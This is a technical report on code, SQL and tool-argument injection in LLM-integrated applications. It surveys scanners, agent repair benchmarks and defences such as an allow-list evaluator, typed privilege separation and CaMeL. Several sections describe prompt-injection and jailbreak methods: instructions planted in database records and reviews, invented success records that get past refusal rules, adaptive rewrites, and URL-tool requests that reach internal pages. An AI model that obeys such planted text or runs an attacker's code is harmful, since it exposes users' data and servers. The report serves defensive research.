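Each agent received a description of a flaw, with no hint of the repair, and changed the code. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every attack in the tests and left the program's legitimate functions working. The attacks included variants of the published exploit, and each variant had to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the official fix. The team replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of using a live model. This simplification is fair because a repaired program should withstand such text wherever it comes from.

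The 20 pairings of five agents with four models repaired, on average, 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and 36.6% of the 75 that do not. The table adds up the results of all pairings for each kind of flaw. The number of attempts per flaw varies because two of the agents work only on Python.

| What goes wrong | Flaws | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs generated code or an expression | 20 | 135 of 400 attempts (34%) |
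| The database runs a generated query | 7 | 16 of 132 (12%) |
| The model chooses a tool or writes its arguments | 7 | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| The program displays unsafe output | 4 | 5 of 64 (8%) |
| The program parses or dispatches output unsafely | 3 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The paper's text sometimes contradicts its table of results. One passage reverses two pairs of scores for the agent OpenHands, and another wrongly describes the 10.8-point gap as a gap to conventional flaws. In the table, two totals for the agent Aider seem to be swapped, but this does not affect the averages.

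Flaws in generated code and expressions were only slightly harder to repair than flaws that need no model. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily see where to make the change because a call to `eval` or `exec` is explicit and confined to one place. The best pairing of agent and model, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of the 20.

The repair rate depends heavily on the model. Across the five agents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, repaired about 10% of all flaws that need a model, and GPT-5.2-Codex repaired about 36%. Because the overall average includes older models, it probably understates what newer ones can do. On the other hand, many of the official fixes were already public, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

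The team also checked whether other factors, such as severity or programming language, could explain why flaws that need a model were harder to repair. After adjusting for one factor at a time, the odds of a successful repair were still about 40% to 44% lower than for other flaws. After adjusting for all the factors together, the odds were only 22% lower, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. Part of the gap may come from those factors. The official fixes for flaws that need a model were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14 for the others.

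Agents failed in 571 attempts. In 219 of these, the patch kept the program working, but at least one attack still succeeded. In another 120, the patch stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function.

CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in LlamaIndex, shows how the second kind of failure happens. LlamaIndex passed SQL from the model straight to SQLite, a small database system, so an attacker could create files with the command `ATTACH DATABASE`. An agent added a filter that searched each query for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" only as a name, such as `SELECT attach FROM emails`. The developers instead used SQLite's authoriser, a function that the database calls for each action a query would perform. Their version blocks attaching a database but allows ordinary reads. SQLite calls it while compiling the query, after parsing has determined whether "attach"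 is a command or a column name.

In a chat program, another agent neutralised HTML on one route by which messages reach the screen but missed a second. The official fix restored the check at the point of display, which every message must pass through.

### Following a model's output to an evaluator

Databases of vulnerabilities cover only flaws that somebody has already found. To look for new ones, researchers scan source code with taint analysis. The scanner marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a sink, a function that could do harm with it. A calculator might contain these lines:

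```python
def ask(question):
    return client.chat(question)     # source: text from the model

def calculate(expression):
    return eval(expression)          # sink: runs its argument

def answer(question):
    return calculate(ask(question))
```

The result of `client.chat` is tainted, and `ask` returns that result, so the output of `ask` is tainted too. Tracing backwards from `eval`, the scanner finds that any value passed to `calculate` will run. The two traces meet in `answer`, so the scanner reports a path from `client.chat` to `eval`. If `calculate` parsed the expression and did the arithmetic itself, the path would have no sink.

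A conventional scanner tracks data from the user's input and may stop tracking it at the model, because the model composes its text instead of copying the question. Treating the model's output as a source of tainted data solves this, and amounts to applying the broader form of Ray and Ligatti's definition of injection.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, used only the backward half of the method. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions such as `eval` and `exec` and traces their callers back until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. It does not follow data, which would take a long time in a large framework, so a person must then check whether text from the model can reach the function that executes code.

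In their preprint, Liu, Deng and colleagues reported 13 flaws in six frameworks. Developers had confirmed 11 of these, and seven had CVE numbers. For the 2024 conference version, they examined 11 frameworks and reported 20 flaws. Developers had confirmed 17, and 13 CVE numbers had been assigned. The later count covers more frameworks, so the two do not conflict.

LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains from the 11 frameworks, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The other seven were false alarms because some functions shared a name with the one the scanner was tracing, some evaluators received text that no outsider could control, and Auto-GPT ran its code in an isolated container.

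An attacker can exploit 17 of the 20 flaws through a prompt. One of these is in Griptape's calculator tool, which ran code without checking it. Most of the others are in components that ask the model for code to analyse tables of data. The study is therefore mainly evidence about unprotected code execution, and only a small part of it concerns values that a developer expected to be something other than code.

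*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner of the same name that also follows the data. The scanner starts with a list of more than 236 sinks and 97 functions that return a model's output. Developers often wrap such functions in their own, so the scanner uses a language model to help identify the wrappers. The model also removes likely false alarms, which are paths where the prompt is entirely fixed text or where there is an adequate check.

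It is hard to tell whether a check is adequate, as NumExpr's first filter showed. He and colleagues recognise that some functions only resemble checks, and they give the model known ways of evading them. But if the model classifies an incomplete filter as adequate, the scanner will omit a real flaw from its report.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, ran the programs instead. Their fuzzer, AgentFuzz, tries many inputs and monitors the results. As He and colleagues describe it, a language model writes prompts suited to an application's functions, and the fuzzer uses feedback from each run to select and alter them. The work covered 20 agent applications and has led to 23 CVE numbers. A prompt that reaches a sink in a running program is better evidence than a path in source code, but the tester first has to get the program running.

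To compare the three tools, He and colleagues collected 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27 of them, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. The totals exaggerate the differences, because the two older tools could not analyse many of the programs at all.

| Kind of flaw | Known flaws | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of the 4 it could analyse | 18 of 22 |
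| SQL injection | 7 | could not analyse | 3 of the 3 it could analyse | 4 of 7 |
| Reading or writing files | 4 | could not analyse | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Forged network requests | 2 | could not analyse | 1 of the 1 it could analyse | 1 of 2 |

The two source-code scanners did almost equally well on code injection. However, 17 of the 35 flaws came from the papers on LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, so those tools may have had an advantage.

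The tools also missed different flaws. LLMSmith did not find the one in LangChain's second calculator, probably because the call to `eval` is in NumExpr's code, not LangChain's. TaintP2X found that flaw but missed two others that LLMSmith caught. All three tools missed four of the 35. TaintP2X builds on an analyser for Python, and the LLMSmith study also concentrated on Python frameworks, so neither tool is suited to a JavaScript calculator like LangChain's.

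He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 GitHub projects with at least 50 stars each. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 projects, 74 of which ended in code or command execution. Developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five of them. The other reports may be false, or the developers may not have replied.

When the team tested the scanner's components on the same projects, it judged 36 of the complete version's 114 reports to be false alarms. That judgement was inexact, since one row of the results lists 95 real paths among 263 candidates and another lists 82 among the same candidates.

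### Attacks on running applications

A flaw in a framework does harm only if an application exposes it, so Liu, Deng and colleagues tested 51 web applications. They chose 24 whose public source code called one of six vulnerable functions and 27 whose descriptions resembled those of vulnerable applications.

Before attacking, the team checked whether each application ran code at all, because a model can invent a plausible result. They asked for values that a model is unlikely to work out by itself, such as a cryptographic hash of a random string. Twenty applications passed. The team then tried to get them to run ordinary system commands, such as one that lists files.

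The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed SQL injection. A plain request was enough for seven of the 16. The team had to get past restrictions in the model or its prompt for another seven, and past restrictions on the code for the other two. Fourteen of the applications let the team take over the server remotely, and four of these also let it obtain full administrator rights.

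Attacks succeeded against 14 of the 24 applications with public code and 3 of the 27 without it. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to being able to read the code. The way they chose the sample explains it at least as well, because the first group contained known vulnerable functions, while nine applications in the second could not run code at all. Seven applications in the first group did not work properly during the test, and 14 of the other 17 were exploitable, so a working application that called one of these functions was usually open to attack.

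### Why these counts are not rates

None of these numbers measures the share of deployed calculators with this fault. The 1.4% in the survey by Ma and colleagues is a share of published flaws, thousands of which have nothing to do with tools. The 17 of 51 applications came from a search for applications likely to be vulnerable. The 75 of 4,772 projects, or 1.6%, is closer to a rate, but each of these projects already contained both a call to a language model and a sink. The scanner also misses some flaws and raises false alarms, and a path in a project's source code does not show that strangers can reach a running copy of the project.

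The number of published flaws also depends on which software people examine. In the test set that He and colleagues assembled, 14 of the 35 flaws are listed under LangChain, a popular library that many researchers have examined. A calculator that a company wrote for its own use will rarely get a CVE number, however unsafe it is. CVE numbers also do not correspond consistently to flaws. Liu, Deng and colleagues list one CVE for three functions in LangChain and three CVEs for a single function in PandasAI.

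Estimating how common the fault is would require testing a random sample of deployed applications that pass a model's output to a tool. The estimate would still depend on whether the sample included programs that people run only for themselves.

Evidence of real attacks is even more limited. The records for LangChain's first calculator and Semantic Kernel's search filter list no known attacks, but they cover only two flaws. An attacker who only copied a secret might also go unnoticed. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that most of the applications kept their OpenAI access keys where any code running on the server could read them.

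## Experiments: do models pass code into an argument?

In a tool call, the model writes the string that reaches the evaluator, and that string does harm only if it contains code. An unguarded `eval` in a calculator would matter much less if models never wrote code into the calculator's argument.

Suppose a user asks a model with a calculator tool to work out `2+len('abc')`, which is Python and not arithmetic. The model may refuse and call no tool. It may rewrite the request as harmless arithmetic, for example by counting the letters itself and sending `2+3`. Or it may copy the expression into the argument, and the evaluator receives code only in this case. In Reiner's three attempts on LoLLMs, the model made no tool call twice and copied the code into the argument once. In NVIDIA's test of LangChain, the model also copied the code. Neither gives a rate at which models do this.

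### SQL queries from a chatbot

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reports early controlled figures from attacks on chatbots built with LangChain's SQL chain. The chain sends the model a template with the database structure and labelled fields for the question, query, result and answer. The model writes the query, and LangChain stops its output before it can generate a made-up result. LangChain then runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and has the model write the answer. A related component, the SQL agent, can run several queries for one question.

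In these experiments the developer wants the model to write code, so they don't test type confusion. But the team let the chatbot read and change every table, so the experiments do show how a model treats a dangerous string when the model is the only safeguard.

When a user typed the SQL command that deletes the table of users, GPT-3.5 with LangChain's own template copied it into the query in all 30 runs. Attackers did not need to know SQL, because the model wrote the SQL itself when asked in plain English to change somebody's phone number, again in all 30 runs. A filter that looks for code in the user's message would miss that request.

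The team then told the model to write only queries that read data, and to answer "REFUSE" to anything else. The model now refused a blunt request to delete the table. But it wrote the delete command in all 30 runs when given a longer request that included an invented record of the same command succeeding.

Another restriction led to a harmless rewrite. The template told the model to return only data belonging to the user who was asking. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote:

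```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2 AND user_id = 1
```

No record has both numbers, so the database returned nothing. But if the user claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the second condition. The same model refused, rewrote or complied depending on the wording of the request.

The team also planted instructions in a job advertisement stored in the database. When another user later asked about the advertisements, the SQL agent replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's in all 30 runs.

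Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six other models, adapting most of the prompts, but report only whether each attack could succeed. GPT-4 needed the most elaborate prompts. The paper's results table shows the attack on the email address as the only one that failed on GPT-4, but the text names a different attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then mentioned the change in their answer or kept repeating it. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions. A low success rate can therefore result from poor instruction-following as well as from caution.

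These models are now old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tried similar techniques on newer models without success. They did not try to improve the prompts, so their result shows only that the old wording no longer works, not that the newer models are safe.

### A command in a data field

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) tested whether models would treat a plain data value as code. The models received JSON data with a field named `on_startup_hook` containing an operating system command. A trial counted as positive if the model wrote a Python script that would read the command from the field and run it.

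DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote such a script in all 100 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 99 of 100. None of the three refused. The 95% confidence interval for 100 of 100 trials is 96.3% to 100%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The models had no tools in these trials, and Schwarz judged the scripts by reading rather than running them. The test therefore measured whether a model will generate code that would run an embedded command, not whether it will put a command into the argument of a live tool. In effect, the models wrote the unsafe evaluator themselves, which is a concern for anyone who has a model write a calculator tool.

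The field's name also supports this reading, since programmers use "startup hook" for something a program runs when it starts. A human might well have written the same script, so the result is only weak evidence that the models mistook data for instructions. It is good evidence that they did not object to running a string from a data file.

In another of Schwarz's tests, the same models had to decode a string of numbers that spelled out a request for a program that records keystrokes. DeepSeek's model refused in 6 of 100 trials, GPT-4o in 27 and Gemini in 37. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because their prompts differ in several ways and some other scores in the second test contradict its scoring rules. Still, it suggests that these models refuse when a request looks harmful, and that running a string from a file does not look harmful.

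### Injection rates in 2026

More recent tests use live agents and newer models, and most of them measure indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition ran on a platform operated by the security company Gray Swan. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks carried over from that platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

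Replaying old attacks makes models look safer than they are, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 tasks with seven agents. Each agent first faced a fixed injection. If that failed, the attacker could revise it, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something in an application.

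| Model | Fixed injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, goal of changing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

The first column, which covers fixed injections, does not rank the models correctly. Haiku 4.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 there, but an attacker who could revise the text succeeded more than twice as often against Haiku 4.5 as against Sonnet 5.

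Developers publish similar figures in system cards, their reports on how they tested a model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic tested in coding environments with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The lower observed rates suggest that attacks succeed within a few attempts on some targets but fail many times on others.

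Shade results are hard to compare across developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models. Rates also vary with the setting. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), which studies injections split into fragments, attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 37.0% of cases with email, 7.4% with GitHub and none with Slack. The scores behind these averages are all multiples of one ninth, so each is probably based on only a few cases.

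*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs such as debugging and deploying software. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. By the language model's judgments, the success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across the models tested. The models' only tool took one shell command per turn, so code in the argument was normal, and the question was whether the command served the user or the attacker.

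### Where an attacker's value reached a typed argument

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested something closer to type confusion. They built a concert website whose assistant had a single tool, which took a web address as its argument and fetched the page. The tool was meant for event data, but it would fetch any page, including administrative pages that only the server could reach. In April 2026 they tried to get seven models to pass the addresses of such pages to the tool.

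The table gives the number of successes in ten trials. For the last two columns, the attacker planted the instruction in a concert review. For the final column, the assistant's prompt also included a list of permitted addresses, which the program did not enforce.

| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, list in prompt |
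|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns for changing data describe the same kind of harm but differ in whether the server's reply confirms the change. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-oss went from ten successes in one column to none in the other, so whether they complied did not depend on the damage the request would do.

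The prompt with the list stopped every direct attack. Against planted reviews, it seems to have helped GPT-oss and made Llama more vulnerable. However, the attackers also added a false claim to the review that the list now included the address they wanted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

There are two more reasons to interpret these numbers with care. All ten trials took place in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones, and Claude Opus 4.6's refusals did become shorter and firmer as the trials went on. Also, except in the column with the empty reply, a trial counted as a successful attack only if the assistant both fetched the page and repeated its contents. A model that made the call and then withheld the result would count as a failed attack, even though a calculator that uses `eval` would already have run the code.

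The attacker's web address pointed to the wrong place but was still valid, much like the file path in Semantic Kernel's second flaw. The experiment therefore shows that some models will put an attacker's value into an argument, but not that they will put code there. The same is true of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), which counted an attack as successful if a string chosen by the attacker appeared in a tool argument. With GPT-4o-mini, this happened in 12 of 20 trials when the first tool's output carried the injection, in 4 when the second did and in 2 when the third did.

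### The missing measurement

None of the rates above separately measures how often a model puts code into a parameter declared as a mathematical expression, a city or a date. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explicitly exclude code injection from their study. Tests of tools meant to run code, such as the shell in *INFUSE* and the Python tool in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), don't measure this either, because the arguments of those tools are supposed to contain code.

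Function-calling benchmarks do not test whether models pass code into an argument either. They typically give a model an ordinary request and a list of tools, and check whether it picks the right tool and supplies the right values. For "What is 15% of 240?", the right call is `calculate` with `0.15*240` or something equivalent. A model can get every such question right without receiving a request that contains code. If a question did ask the calculator to evaluate `2+len('abc')`, a benchmark that rewards values matching the request might well mark the verbatim copy as correct.

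Some security tests score calls in a similar way. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model calls the attacker's tool. A stricter version also checks that the call includes every argument the schema marks as required, but not what those arguments contain. Under either rule, a calculator call containing `2+3` would score the same as one containing an expression that opens a file.

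The missing test would be easy to run. A researcher could offer a model the calculator from the beginning of this report, send it requests that contain code, and record the argument it passes without evaluating it. A parser for the small arithmetic grammar could automatically separate arguments that copy the code from those that rewrite it as harmless arithmetic. The requests should include both harmless code, such as `len('abc')`, and code that opens files, to show whether a model is responding to danger or to the fact that the text is not arithmetic. Some should come from the user and others from a web page that another tool has fetched, and the researcher should let an attacker revise the requests that fail to get code into the argument.

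### Why a refusal rate is not a structural check

A refusal rate covers only the requests that a tester chose, and an attacker can learn from each refusal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. The best method succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of the harmful goals, depending on the model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Rewriting the prompt does not get code past an arithmetic parser, which rejects `open('notes.txt').read()` every time.

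The model also has to judge a string without knowing what will evaluate it, because the tool's definition usually doesn't specify whether the evaluator is `eval` or a parser that supports only four operations. An escape expression like Reiner's can contain brackets, dots and unfamiliar names, but so can a legitimate formula from a technical library. Refusing every doubtful string would fail many honest users, and accepting anything that resembles a formula would let some attacks through.

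Refusals are still useful because they make attacks harder, as the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *BrowseSafe++* shows. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts has to spend more time and money, and the service's operator may notice and block the account. With indirect injection, the attacker may not get that many attempts, because each one may require a user to open the planted page. In that case, the success rate of a single attempt matters more than the rate after 64.

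A refusal can also alert an operator, but only if the model flags the problem and the application records it. Models often flag nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found explicit refusals in at most 1.0% of trials for every model, although most of the attacks failed. Some agents may never have read the planted text, and others presumably read it and carried on with their task. In *Bad Memory* (2026), GPT-5.2 never followed an injected instruction to use a tool without authorisation, but it did not identify the instruction as malicious either, so an operator watching for refusals would have missed the attack.

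A parser can provide more reliable warnings, since the program can log every argument the parser rejects, along with the request that led to it. Some of these warnings would be false, because a harmless argument such as `15% of 240` also fails to parse. The model's judgement matters more for tools that must accept code, such as those that analyse tables of data, because the model's refusal may be the only thing that stops a harmful program before it reaches the sandbox.

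## Tests of defences: parsing, constrained output, restricted types and isolation

A program of fewer than 40 lines can reject everything except arithmetic, so a calculator tool does not have to depend on the model's refusals. This approach is harder to apply to richer input, and tools that have to run code also need other protection.

### An allow-list evaluator

The program below follows the handbook's main recommendation. It uses `ast`, Python's module for syntax trees, and never calls `eval`.

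```python
import ast, operator

def power(base, exponent):
    if abs(base) > 1000 or abs(exponent) > 100:
        raise ValueError("power too large")
    return base ** exponent

BINARY = {
    ast.Add: operator.add,
    ast.Sub: operator.sub,
    ast.Mult: operator.mul,
    ast.Div: operator.truediv,
    ast.Pow: power,
}

def visit(node, depth=0):
    if depth > 50:
        raise ValueError("nested too deeply")
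    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.USub):
        return -visit(node.operand, depth + 1)
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in BINARY:
        left = visit(node.left, depth + 1)
        right = visit(node.right, depth + 1)
        return BINARY[type(node.op)](left, right)
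    raise ValueError("not allowed: " + type(node).__name__)

def calculate(text):
    if len(text) > 200:
        raise ValueError("too long")
    tree = ast.parse(text.strip(), mode="eval")
    return visit(tree.body)
```

`calculate` first checks the string's length, because a large or complex enough string can crash Python's parser. `ast.parse` then builds the syntax tree without running the text. Its `eval` mode, which is unrelated to the `eval` function, accepts only a single expression, so import and assignment statements fail here.

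`visit` has rules for numbers, minus signs and operations on two values, and its last line raises an error for any other node. For an operation on two values, `visit` looks up the operator in the `BINARY` dictionary and calls the function stored there. The rule for numbers tests for exact types because Python also treats text as a constant and counts `True` as a kind of integer.

For `0.15*(240+60)`, the program takes these steps:

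| Node | What `visit` does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| multiplication | visits both sides | |
| number 0.15 | returns it | 0.15 |
| addition | visits both sides | |
| number 240 | returns it | 240 |
| number 60 | returns it | 60 |
| addition | calls `operator.add` | 300 |
| multiplication | calls `operator.mul` | 45.0 |

The brackets have no node of their own, since they only determine the shape of the tree.

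For `2+len('abc')`, the top node is an addition, which is allowed. `visit` returns 2 for the left side and then reaches a call on the right. It has no rule for calls, so it raises an error without looking up the name `len`. Semantic Kernel's original test for a lambda checked only the outermost node, and a test like that would have accepted this expression.

The evaluator also prevents some wrong answers. It rejects `2^3`, for which `eval` returns 1, and `15 % 240`, for which `eval` returns a remainder. The program can return the error message to the model, which can then try again with `2**3` or `0.15*240`.

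The limits on length, depth and powers are arbitrary, and a developer should test them on ordinary requests. Each plus sign in a long sum adds a level to the tree, so a plain sum of 52 numbers exceeds the depth limit of 50 and is rejected. The limit on powers stops `9**9**9`. An expression of 200 characters can still multiply many permitted powers together, but the result has fewer than 10,000 digits.

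`visit` calculates while it checks, which breaks King's rule that parsing should finish before execution begins. This is harmless in a calculator that only does arithmetic, because a calculation abandoned partway has no side effects. If a developer adds a function that does have side effects, the program should check the whole tree before evaluating any of it.

### What each new feature adds

Users will soon ask for square roots and pi, and each addition gives the developer more to check.

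| Addition | Example | What the developer must check |
|---|---|---|
| named constants | `2*pi*3` | that every name leads to a number |
| functions | `sqrt(16)` | the name, the number of arguments, and what the function does at what cost |
| text | `len('abc')` | what each operator does to text |
| attributes | `(2).real` | every permitted pair of value type and attribute |
| methods on tables | `df["price"].mean()` | every method, and anything it can read, write or call |

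Named constants need only a dictionary of numbers, but functions need more care because a new function can bypass an existing limit. If the developer adds Python's built-in `pow`, then `pow(9, 9**9)` computes the huge number that the limit on `**` was meant to prevent. Allowing strings creates a similar problem, since `'a'*10**9` produces a billion characters using only multiplication and a permitted power.

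Allowing attribute access is riskier, because attackers used it to get past the restrictions in LoLLMs and Langroid. A rule for attributes should therefore allow only those on a list, such as `real` on a number.

### Imposing structure before the tool runs

A developer can also restrict the argument before the tool receives it. In JSON Schema, the `pattern` setting does this reliably, but `format` does not.

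The `format` keyword names a kind of text, such as `date` or `email`. In JSON Schema 2020-12 it is an annotation by default, so a validator may record it without checking the value. A parameter with `"format": "date"` can therefore accept `open('notes.txt').read()`. Some validators check formats if the developer enables it. However, the standard has no format for arithmetic, and a validator will usually ignore an invented one such as `"math-expression"`.

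`pattern` gives a regular expression that the text must match. However, a match anywhere in the text is enough unless the pattern marks the beginning and the end:

```json
{"type": "string", "pattern": "[0-9+*/(). -]+"}
{"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9+*/(). -]{1,200}$"}
```

The pattern on the first line accepts the call that opens a file because the call contains a bracket. The pattern on the second line rejects the call because it requires every character to be on the list. It still accepts unbalanced brackets and powers that take a lot of computation.

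The schema can also avoid expressions in text form altogether. A developer can define an operation as an object with an operator from a fixed list and two sides, each of which is a number or another operation. The model then sends the syntax tree itself:

```json
{"op": "*", "left": 0.15, "right": {"op": "+", "left": 240, "right": 60}}
```

The tool has no expression to parse, and no field can hold a function call. This format requires more output than an expression such as `0.15*(240+60)`, and the tool still has to limit nesting depth and powers.

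Grammar-constrained generation applies the grammar's rules while the model is writing. The model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At each step, the program running it excludes every token that would make a valid output impossible, then chooses among the rest. With the small arithmetic grammar, if the output so far is `2*(3`, the next token may begin with a digit, a decimal point, an operator or a closing bracket. The output cannot end there because a bracket is still open.

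Strict schemas, which most large providers offer, apply the same idea to JSON. Since releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has also let developers attach their own grammar to a tool, written as a regular expression or in the syntax of Lark, a Python parsing library. vLLM offers similar control to people who run models on their own servers.

Constrained output can make a wrong answer harder to notice. If a user asks the calculator to open a file and the model decides to call the tool, the grammar forces the model to write arithmetic. The evaluator may then return a plausible number unrelated to the request. Developers should let the model answer without calling the tool.

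The tool still has to check what it receives, because the constraint applies only when the model's output comes from that provider with that setting turned on, and the developer of an MCP server does not control which applications call it. An output that reaches its length limit can also stop in the middle of an expression. In the three-set model, constrained generation reduces the set of strings the model can produce, but the evaluator still accepts the same strings unless a check runs before it.

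Some tool frameworks link a type name to a parser. *Accurate and safe LLM numerical calculations using Interpreter and LLMTool*, a blog post about the Wolfram Language, defines a calculator whose parameter has the type `"ComputedNumber"`. Wolfram's `Interpreter` function converts the model's text to that type before the tool's code runs, so the tool receives a number instead of a string.

In the post's examples, the interpreter evaluates `1+1` to 2 and rejects `1+Quit[]`, which contains a command to end the session. It also accepts sines, definite integrals and variables defined elsewhere in the session. A permitted calculation can take a long time, so the post recommends limits on time and memory.

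These few examples are weak evidence that the interpreter is safe. It accepts a definite integral, whose result is a number, and refuses an indefinite one, whose result is a formula. This suggests that it may evaluate some expressions before deciding whether to accept them, as NumExpr does. The post does not test an expression that has a side effect and then returns a number. Such a test would show whether the check runs early enough to prevent the side effect.

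### Restricting what untrusted text can become

The same principle can protect a model from untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent split in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but cannot choose the whole system's actions. Those are chosen by a privileged agent, which receives only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

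None of these types can hold an instruction in words. A long list of numbers could encode one, so Jacob and colleagues also keep lists short. The quarantined agent can store free text in an opaque variable, which the privileged agent can insert where it is needed without reading the text.

They built three agents this way and compared them with unprotected versions. A shopping agent received each product review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. A calendar agent received the other person's suggested meeting times as choices from a list of one-hour slots. A bug-fixing agent received a category of bug, file numbers and line numbers instead of the written bug report.

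| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | Attacks succeeding, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each agent, so the zero success rates alone would not show much about a determined attacker. The design is stronger evidence, because rewording an instruction does not help the attacker if only numbers can get through. The team enforced the types with the providers' structured output feature. Checking the types in the program that passes the values on would remove the dependence on that feature.

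An attacker can still pass false information through the permitted types. A false review can receive a support score of 10, and the privileged agent may then buy a bad product. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and treat deception as a separate problem.

How much performance an agent loses depends on how much of the useful information fits the types. Meeting times fit well, so the calendar agent lost none. A bug report often explains in prose what should have happened, and a line number can't replace that. To recover some of the loss, Jacob and colleagues added a planner that explored the code and wrote three possible repair plans without seeing the report. A judge that had seen the report returned only the number of the best plan. Even so, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than the unprotected version.

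### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, allows free text but controls where it can go. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it builds on his 2023 proposal for an assistant with two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text.

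Willison's original design still let planted text change the data that a plan uses. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the notes can make it return the attacker's instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

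In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to tell Anna the March invoice total with 20% tax added, the program might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_invoice("March")
total = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice, float)
send_message("Anna", total * 1.2)
```

The model writes these lines before any program opens the invoice, so planted text cannot add a step that forwards the user's emails. CaMeL's own interpreter parses the plan with `ast` and runs it one node at a time, much like the allow-list evaluator. The interpreter also records where each value came from, so a policy can allow a message to Anna but require the user's approval before sending anything to an address found in an untrusted document.

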